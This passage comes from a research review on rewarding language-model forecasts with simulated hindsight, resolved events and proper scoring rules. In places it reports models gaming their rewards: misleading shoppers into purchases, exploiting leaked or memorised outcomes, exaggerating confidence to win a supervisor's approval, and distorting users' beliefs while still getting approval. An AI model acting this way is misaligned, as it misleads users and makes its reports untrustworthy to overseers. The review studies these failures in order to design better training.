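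The argument is right that exaggeration is no longer rewarded for its own sake, but it does not show that the resulting advice is accurate, because the simulator's errors carry over to the assistant. Suppose the simulator estimates an 80% chance that the television has the right resolution, when the true chance is 30%. The simulator then values the purchase at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, although its true expected value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The assistant therefore gets the highest reward by getting the customer to buy, and if the customer is hesitant, it may have to mislead them to do so.

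The problem is easier to see when the advice is a forecast. Suppose a simulator assigns an event probability m and randomly draws an outcome with that probability. Training then scores the model's forecast against that outcome. A forecast of m gets the best expected Brier score, and even a polished argument can't improve it. But the model learns the simulator's errors, just as it would learn a mistaken judge's errors. If the evidence supports a 20% chance that a party will win and the simulator assigns 45%, training pulls the model towards 45%.

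If the simulator is a copy of the model from before training, the method would not teach a forecaster anything new about the election. It could still be useful, because it rewards the model for stating what it already believed instead of a number that impresses a judge. The improvement in the shop was also in honest reporting, and the assistant there usually had access to the answer.

Liang and colleagues' design only partly protects against persuasion, because the judge sees the conversation as well as the outcome and can still give credit for a pleasant manner. To fully protect forecast scores, a developer would have to compute them from only the probability and the simulated outcome, and hide the model's argument from both the simulator and the judge.

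Recent work on AI research agents, which propose and run machine learning experiments, shows what can happen when the simulator reads the answer it is scoring. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces slow experiments with a language model's predictions of their results, and warns that these predictions can differ from the real results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured how such errors grow. As training went on, the researchers ran the trained model's latest proposals for real and compared the results with the predicted rewards. Among other measures, they tracked the share of rewarded proposals that were actually worse than their group's average.

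| Training step | Wrongly rewarded, fixed predictor | Wrongly rewarded, predictor updated with real results |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18% | 30–36% |
| 64 | 46% | 30–36% |
| 128 | 55% | 30–36% |

The fixed predictor did better than chance at first but worse than chance by the end, because the proposals changed and more and more of them were unlike anything it had learned from. Fresh results kept the other predictor useful. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) also trains its predictor on real results, in this case the rewards from executed experiments. Such experiments finish soon enough to correct a predictor during a training run, whereas a simulator of six-year policy effects would get its first correction only after six years.

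Liang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee does not remove this difficulty. They prove that if hindsight covers N steps and ignores everything later, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits at one step. With benefits between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. It shrinks because the discount makes distant benefits count for little. A forecast works the other way round, since all of its value appears at resolution, and hindsight that stops a year earlier may contain none of it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may miss the causal links in long processes with many stages.

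### Ratings after real consequences

A developer could instead wait and ask users again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. It prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them to rate it again when it detects an email on the same topic with similar wording. In a two-week trial, eight people supplied 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

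Trust fell in 32 of the pairs and rose in 8. One participant repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed the policy. Another looked up several papers after a conversation about a school project, then raised the accuracy rating.

This is weak evidence, though it points the same way as the shopping study. Trust was the only one of five dimensions to show a statistically significant change (p = .045), and that change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. More than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic does not prove that the user has seen the result of any advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the later ratings.

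A month-long experiment offers firmer evidence that early and late measures can give different results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI companions tuned to seek a relationship with the user with others tuned to avoid one. The relationship-seeking companions improved people's mood during conversations more, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions and people's psychosocial health did not improve. Training that rewarded mood after each chat would have favoured the relationship-seeking companions.

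Later ratings can also mislead, because users may still not have noticed the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had already acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often said they regretted it. It was above average where users had come to believe something false and showed no sign of having noticed.

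The low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected, because expressions of regret helped the classifier identify them. The high ratings are more informative. Users can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what happened, and someone who still believes a false forecast will keep approving of it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how far users' short-term preferences carry over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the model chose from more replies. Training a reward model on early judgments therefore does not always lead to the collapse seen in Liang and colleagues' shop, but this reward model also gave little protection against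 disempowering replies.

Luck also affects forecasts, though it mattered little in the shop. A television either has 8K resolution or lacks it, so a disappointed customer had usually received bad advice. But a user who rates a forecaster after the event may blame a sound one or praise a reckless one because of luck. Once the outcome is known, a developer can score the stated probability against it instead of using the user's opinion.

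## Training on events that have already resolved

Developers can often score a forecast without waiting for the outcome, because they know about events that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training text ends. A model whose text ends in March 2026 has not seen the result of an election held that October, but once the election is over, its developers can look up the winner. They can then ask the model to forecast the election, compare its answer with the result and reward it within seconds. This is retrospective training. The reward depends on how well the forecast matches the result, so a persuasive argument for a bad forecast does not increase it.

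### From a news archive to a reward

A training run needs thousands of questions, more than people usually write. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions per article, each with a short answer taken from the text. For example, one question produced by this method was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly settle and picked the best of the rest. Of about 745,000 candidates, 52,183 passed all the filters.

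During training, the model receives the question and some evidence from before the information cutoff. Chandak and colleagues supplied up to five passages from a news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The model then typically writes four or eight separate forecasts.

Training also requires knowing whether each event happened, which *Future-as-Label* determines by using a separate model to check later articles. This model is not given the forecasts and stays fixed during training, so the forecaster cannot influence its answers. Its mistakes add noise to the rewards but do not favour any style of argument.

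Suppose the four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their rewards, the negative Brier scores, are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. The training algorithm GRPO subtracts this average, leaving −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. It then makes the reasoning behind the two higher forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the two lower ones less likely. If the event had not happened, it would have done the reverse.

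Standard GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation, which is a mistake for forecasting. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can change the probability that training aims for. If an event has a 10% chance and a model's forecasts are all close to 10%, small differences between the forecasts change the Brier score about nine times as much when the event happens as when it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this extra weight, so the rare cases in which the event happens lose most of their influence. According to the paper's formula, training then pulls the forecasts towards about 1%.

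In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were extreme (10% or lower, or 90% or higher) after training with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

### Results from five training systems

*Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. On 1,265 later questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199, with unreadable answers counted as 0.25. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. The best version closed about two fifths of the gap between the original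 model and the market.

Long training runs in this experiment tended to produce gibberish, so the researchers added a scorer to the outcome reward that deducted points for nonsense and missing explanations. The scorer could also add points for good explanations. Because this bonus depends on how plausible an explanation seems, it gives the model a small opportunity to game the scorer's approval, which the outcome reward alone would not.

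*Future-as-Label* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The researchers tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters (0.179 against 0.211). Its average calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

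Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a bigger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Mantic's research agents gathered evidence on about 10,000 questions before training began. The test used a Metaculus score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score by about 7 points, to slightly above those of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points.

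This result needs some caution because the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran until December 2025. Training could therefore have taught the model something about the test period.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence as well as to forecast. The model searched a dated news archive and forecast each event from several dates, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. All the events came after the model's release. The researchers scored forecasts with the version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers. It adds up the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2.

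| Training system | Training questions | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, single model | 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues (0–2 scale) | 3,965 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Thinking Machines (higher is better) | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 |

The four tests used different questions, so the rows do not rank the systems.

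To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues also saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and had several models forecast from them without searching. Given the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the original. Using the trained model's articles instead of the original's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, so the model had mainly become better at choosing probabilities. But the trained model was still 0.035 better when neither version saw any articles, so part of its advantage may come from learning how this type of question usually turns out.

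Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions without answer choices, so it had to name an answer and give the probability that it was right. When they used only an adapted Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A good guess added little reward under that rule, since at 10% confidence a correct answer scored only 0.19 and a wrong one scored −0.01. Adding an extra point for every correct answer cut the "Unknown" share to about 4%. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 later questions.

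Another language model judged whether each named answer matched the correct one. The process therefore still relied on a judge, but the judge only had to compare an answer with a known fact, and manual checks found it was right at least 95% of the time.

Han and colleagues' FutureWorld instead asks about events that haven't happened yet and waits a day for each outcome, so the answers cannot leak. But it produces only about 320 usable questions a day, so it would need more than five months to match Chandak and colleagues' 52,183 questions.

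### The longest horizon available

Let c be the model's training cutoff, t the date from which it forecasts, s the date on which the question resolves, and n today's date. Retrospective training requires

c ≤ t < s ≤ n.

The forecast date, t, cannot be earlier than the training cutoff, c, because the training data may include what happened after t. The question's resolution date, s, also cannot be later than today, n. The horizon, s − t, can therefore be no longer than n − c, the time since the cutoff.

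Suppose the run that starts on 1 January 2027 uses a model with a training cutoff of 1 April 2026, nine months earlier.

| Horizon | Forecast dates available |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 April to 22 December 2026 |
| 3 months | 1 April to 1 October 2026 |
| 6 months | 1 April to 1 July 2026 |
| 9 months | 1 April 2026 only |
| 6 years | None |

A model can get plenty of practice at ten-day interest rate forecasts. It can practice a nine-month election forecast only from a single starting date, and only for elections that finished just before the training run began. It cannot practice the six-year tax forecast.

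A fair test reduces the available horizon further. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* starts every test forecast after the last training question has resolved. The training and test horizons must then fit into the nine months one after the other, so if they are equal, each can be at most four and a half months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also suggests leaving a buffer of a few months, because stated training cutoffs are unreliable. A two-month buffer reduces the maximum to three and a half months.

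Training also teaches the model about the period it has to forecast. Once it has trained on the outcome of a September event, it can no longer make a true six-month forecast from June. Paleka and colleagues point out that training on events in date order does not solve this, because the model then learns to predict only a short way beyond the last event it trained on. To keep later outcomes from influencing any six-month forecast, the model would have to make all the forecasts before training on any of their outcomes, and nine months leaves room for only one such round.

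This may matter little if the model sees each event only once. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. But in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, going through the questions more than once led to severe overfitting because the model learned the outcomes.

### Using an older model

An older training cutoff allows longer forecasting horizons. A model trained on text up to 2013 could forecast how a 2014 policy would affect investment figures for 2020. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows does not reliably restore an earlier state of knowledge, according to research cited in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

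Researchers could use a model from several years ago, or train a new one only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes the second approach, training a separate model for each yearly cutoff on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To check the cutoffs, its researchers measured how well each model predicted text from different years. The model with a 2020 cutoff did steadily worse on text from after 2020, as it should.

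The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are less capable. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that they lose very little ability. Its largest model, with 4 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens, comes close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B on tests of common sense and language comprehension. But those are small models too, and most of the successful forecasters above started with 14 to 120 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its date-limited models' forecasts as a conservative lower bound on the accuracy that remains without leakage.

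Some projects go back much further. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a cutoff that would in principle allow horizons of more than a century. Later text is hard to keep out, however, and the paper gives the example of a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from the scanned pages.

Long-horizon rewards would also improve the old model rather than the one people want to use. A developer would still need to show that what a small model learns by forecasting 2020 from 2014 helps a much larger model forecast 2033 from 2027.

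### Search results from the future

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches the forecaster. It inflates test scores, and in training it also changes what the model learns. If one of four attempts finds a page that reveals the result, that attempt will probably earn the highest reward, and training will make similar searches more likely, even though they are useless for events that haven't happened yet.

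Search engines are a major source of leaks, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100 pages for each of some 390 resolved questions, using searches restricted to dates before the question opened. A language model rated the pages for leaks, and a sample of its ratings was checked against human ratings.

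| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since their publication date. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a 2017 missile database that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a December 2023 launch. Other pages gave the wrong date for their last update.

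El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions where the search had found the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks. Almost all of the apparent improvement from search therefore came from leaks.

Older cutoffs make the problem worse because web pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A developer who uses an older model to reach longer horizons will therefore need better control over search.

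One fix is to have another model read each search result and remove anything from after the cutoff. Ma and colleagues tested this with four models on 300 questions, using a score from 0 to 100. The models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with both a date filter and this content filter, and 72 to 73 with only the date filter. Leaks probably explain much of the difference between the two filtered setups, but the content filter also discarded more than half of the results, including some legitimate ones such as published schedules of future events.

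An audit found later facts in 1.37% of the results that passed the filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar 1.5% for its own filter, which caught 320 of 341 leaks but also removed 30% of the clean results. Even these low rates add up across a training run. If a forecaster reads eight results per forecast, and each has an independent 1.37% chance of leaking, it will see a later fact in about one forecast in ten, although not necessarily the answer.

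A safer approach is to search only an archive saved at the time. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and excluded the month before each question resolved. This removed some useful evidence, and several major news agencies do not allow the archive to copy their articles. Even with an archive, a modern search tool can reveal later events if it ranks old articles by their later importance. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, prominently returned results about the city's virology institute.

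### Questions that reveal their answers

Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" If this question resolved by 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a question about whether an event will happen before 2036 can have resolved by now only if the event has happened.

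Using questions with distant deadlines but known answers to get around the horizon limit teaches a model to answer "yes" to every question with a distant deadline. Events that have not happened yet are missing from the training data, so always answering "yes" to these questions earns the best reward. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred through this kind of reasoning.

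Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer would be known by now. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* applies a similar rule to its test questions, which must have been originally due to close before the researchers built the dataset. It does not describe the same rule for its training questions, where the leak would affect the rewards.

Questions generated from news can also give away their answers, because the model that writes them has already read the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer outright. They removed about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting questions, and caught the rest with a text search. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than it was before training, whereas training with the leaks removed improved it.

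Less obvious clues to the answer remain. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even simple classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of one set of generated yes-or-no questions correctly.

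### Outcomes the model already remembers

The model may also know the outcome from its own training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple formula. Let b be the squared error of an honest forecast, and let w be how far memory moves the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The Brier score then improves by

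b × w × (2 − w).

Suppose an honest forecast is 0.2 and the event happens, so the squared error b is 0.64. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 0.6, reduces the error to 0.16, which is three quarters of the reduction a perfect memory would give. Memory also reduces the error most when the outcome was surprising, so a reward based on outcomes favors memory most on the questions where honest reasoning does worst.

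Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but left the outcomes in for only one copy. With 64 documents about each question, the copy trained with the outcomes had a Brier score that was better by 0.063. The advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

Leakage of this kind is hard to detect in models already in use. A common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, because they knew more about the period just after their training text ended. A more careful test found a sudden change of 0.078 at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is consistent with leakage. It found no significant change for DeepSeek-V3.1,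 Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

The simplest way to keep a model from remembering outcomes is to use only events that happened after its release, as Ye and colleagues did. Chandak and colleagues did this for their test, but they trained a model released in April 2025 on events from January 2024 onwards. The developer had not published a training cutoff, and when asked for it, the model usually gave October 2023 or June 2024. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded the model for remembering outcomes instead of forecasting them.

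### The questions this covers

With recent models, retrospective training suits questions that resolve within a few months and have published answers. Examples include central bank decisions, court rulings, company results and a share's movement over the next month. A share's return over five years takes too long to resolve. The effect of a tax credit would be unsuitable even with a model from 2013, because no archive records it directly.

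Even within the available horizons, some topics also get many more questions than others. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency, while generated questions tend to cover whatever is in the news. A company that closes gets fewer articles afterwards, so a generator is less likely to produce questions about its later results, even though someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about them beforehand.

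Some evidence suggests that the method helps with the longer horizons inside its range. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, rather than one, improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome. But their test covered only three months of events. Chandak and colleagues found that training made forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

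## What proper scoring rules guarantee and what they leave open

Once an event has resolved, the developer needs a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, guarantee that the honest probability earns the best expected score. A formula that simply subtracts the distance between the forecast and the outcome rewards exaggeration instead. If the evidence supports a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 loses 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 points on average under this formula, while a forecast of 1 loses only 0.40. The guarantee of proper scoring rules applies only to questions that get an outcome, and only if the developer doesn't distort the score by rescaling it or adding certain kinds of bonus.

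### Why the honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956.

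The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let q be the true belief and p the stated probability. The reward is −(1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability q, and −p² if it does not. The expected reward is therefore

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

= −p² + 2pq − q

= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report. It is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through an example in which a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely and reports 0.6, for an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 1 would raise it to 0.40.

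The second term, q(1 − q), depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning given everything except the latest poll, and either an 80% or a 20% chance once the poll is included. An honest forecaster who skips the poll has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and one who reads it has an expected score of 0.16. Ye and colleagues call this 0.09 difference an information gap. They call the increase in expected Brier score from stating a probability other than the one the evidence supports a reporting gap. They prove that training on a strictly proper score amounts to minimising the sum of the two gaps. The Brier score therefore rewards useful research as well as honest reporting.

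In training, a proper scoring rule computes the reward from the model's forecast and the real outcome, whether or not the model believes its forecast. The forecast that earns the most reward on average is therefore the frequency with which such events happen, given the evidence the model has read. A model that is sincerely overconfident still loses reward and can learn from that.

But every proper scoring rule needs an outcome, so properness does nothing to shorten the six-year wait for the tax credit forecast.

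### The log score and confident errors

The other common rule is the logarithmic score, or log score, which rewards a forecast of p with log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that it is also strictly proper. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected reward is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope of this curve in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum.

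The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. The table gives the penalties for an event that does not happen, using natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the penalty for being wrong under the Brier score, but adds 2.3 points under the log score. This makes the log score a better check on unjustified near-certainty, but it also lets a single surprise outweigh hundreds of ordinary forecasts. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that people who lose enormous numbers of points this way may overreact.

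Developers usually limit the penalty so that one example cannot dominate a training run, but a careless limit can make the scoring rule improper. Ye and colleagues show this for a rule that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when that outcome occurs. Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance. A forecast of zero gets the same penalty as a forecast of 0.05% if the event happens, and a slightly better score if it does not, so the best strategy is to falsely claim certainty. The distortion is tiny for most questions, but it affects forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" can matter a great deal.

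Two proper rules can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, so choosing a rule means deciding which mistakes matter more. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes the disagreement. Suppose events happen 10% of the time, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 25%. Under the Brier score, their average losses exceed that of a 10% forecast by 0.008 and 0.023, so the first forecaster is better. Under the log score, the differences are 0.144 and 0.072, so the second is better.

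### Training one model on five proper rules

Every proper scoring rule has the same optimum, but a training run never reaches it, so the choice of rule could still affect the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b five times, changing only the scoring rule. They trained on 7,076 resolved questions and tested on 965, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026.

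Besides the Brier and log scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of the event. They also tried two rules from the beta family, which lets a developer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight around 50%.

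| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who ignored the questions and always said 28.5% would get a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. The untrained model beat this score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's lead. The constant forecaster would also have a calibration error of zero, so good calibration alone is little evidence that a model can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

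All five rules improved the model, and the gaps between the best four are small. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training three times each to check how much the results depended on chance. This time the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, so neither rule has a clear lead in accuracy. The log-trained models were again better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log-trained model was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one.

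Beta(8,8) probably did worst because its reward barely changes between, say, 5% and 20%. Most of these events did not happen, so many good forecasts lie in that range. The rule is strictly proper, but its maximum is so flat there that it is hard to reach in training.

The Brier and log models also reached similar scores in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are systematically too high or too low), more information (differences between forecasts that track the outcomes) and less noise (differences that do not). Both rules reduced bias by similar amounts. Under Brier training, added information improved the original Brier score by 3.7% and noise reduction improved it by 0.4%. Under log training, the figures were 1.3% and 2.6%. The pattern persisted in the repeated runs. It could matter in practice because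 averaging several forecasts removes noise but cannot add information that none of them contains. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training.

### How rescaling spoils the guarantee

The standard version of GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of forecasts, which can reward exaggerated forecasts. Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless because, as Ye and colleagues prove, it doesn't change the direction of the expected update.

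The error from the division can also grow during training. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are all near 0.7. Without the division, training pushes the forecast up when the event happens and down when it doesn't happen. These pushes cancel out on average, so the forecast stays near 0.7.

The division makes the two pushes equally strong, but the event happens more often than not, so the forecast rises. The same imbalance exists at 0.8 and 0.9, so the forecast keeps rising towards 1. This also happens with the log score.

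Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in an experiment with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and trained a minimal model to predict that chance using the log score. With the division, the model learned to give 1%, the lowest available probability, to every category whose true chance was below 50%, and 99%, the highest, to every category above it. Without the division, its predictions were close to the true chances.

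They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of real biology experiments in which researchers had disrupted a gene and measured the effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no calls was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

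Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in event forecasting. Their model's Brier score (on the 0–2 scale) was 0.731 before training. Training on the log score improved it to 0.687 without the division but worsened it to 0.779 with the division. Training on the Brier score gave a similar gap (0.673 against 0.763), though roughly half of that gap came from unusable answers, which were scored as the worst possible forecast.

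Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because training would then have traded accuracy against similarity to that model.

### Adding a judge's approval to the score

A developer with too few outcomes to train on may want to add a judge's rating to the reward, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes. Whether this is safe depends on whether the rating changes with the stated probability.

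Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a forecast gets a Brier score with probability s, because only some questions resolve in time, while a judge rates every forecast. The judge likes bold predictions and adds a bonus of b times p, so a prediction that an event will happen earns more the more firmly the model states it. The expected reward is

−s[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] + bp.

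Its slope is −2s(p − q) + b, which is zero at

p = q + b/(2s).

The best report is now too high by b/(2s), with the report capped at 1. With b = 0.02, the bonus never exceeds 0.02 points. The error is 0.01 if every forecast gets a score, but 0.10 if only one in ten does, so the best report is 80% when the evidence supports 70%. The judge is no more biased in the second case, but the bonus has more effect because the outcomes that would counteract it arrive less often.

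Discounting late rewards has the same effect. Suppose every forecast eventually gets a score, but the training run reduces a reward's value by 10% for each month of delay. After T months, 0.9ᵀ replaces s in the formula. The error is about 0.03 for a nine-month election forecast and 0.10 for a forecast that resolves in 22 months. For the six-year tax forecast, the score has lost 99.95% of its weight, and the best report is 1 whatever the evidence supports.

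The developer can correct for some of this. If one forecast in ten gets a score, multiplying those scores by ten brings the error back down to 0.01 but makes training noisier. No multiplier helps with questions that never resolve during the run. The correction also assumes that the model cannot predict which forecasts will get a score. If it can infer from a question's date that short forecasts always get one and long forecasts never do, s is 1 for the short ones and 0 for the long ones. It can then learn to make accurate short forecasts and bold long ones.

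In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of formula for AI agents that must state their confidence before acting. In their model, a supervisor approves an action if the agent's stated confidence is high enough, and the agent earns one reward for calibration and another for acting. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with stated confidence, the agent's best report is too high by an amount proportional to the weight on acting divided by twice the weight on the Brier score.

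A fixed approval threshold makes the agent's reported probability jump instead. Suppose the supervisor approves anything at 90% or higher and the agent's real chance of success is 70%. Claiming 90% worsens its expected Brier score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, so the agent gains from the false claim whenever approval is worth more than 0.04. Approval could be worth far less and still tempt an agent at 89%, but would have to be worth far more to tempt one at 30%, so exaggeration is concentrated among agents whose real chances are just below the threshold.

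Lovén and colleagues tested their theory in 540 configurations by sampling several answers from language models and selecting the one with the highest combined reward. The results supported all five of their predictions and held in two more model families. However, selecting among finished answers is milder than training, and nobody has measured b for judges of real forecasts. Raters in the ACE tournament gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which might suggest a small b, but the raters never saw the probabilities.

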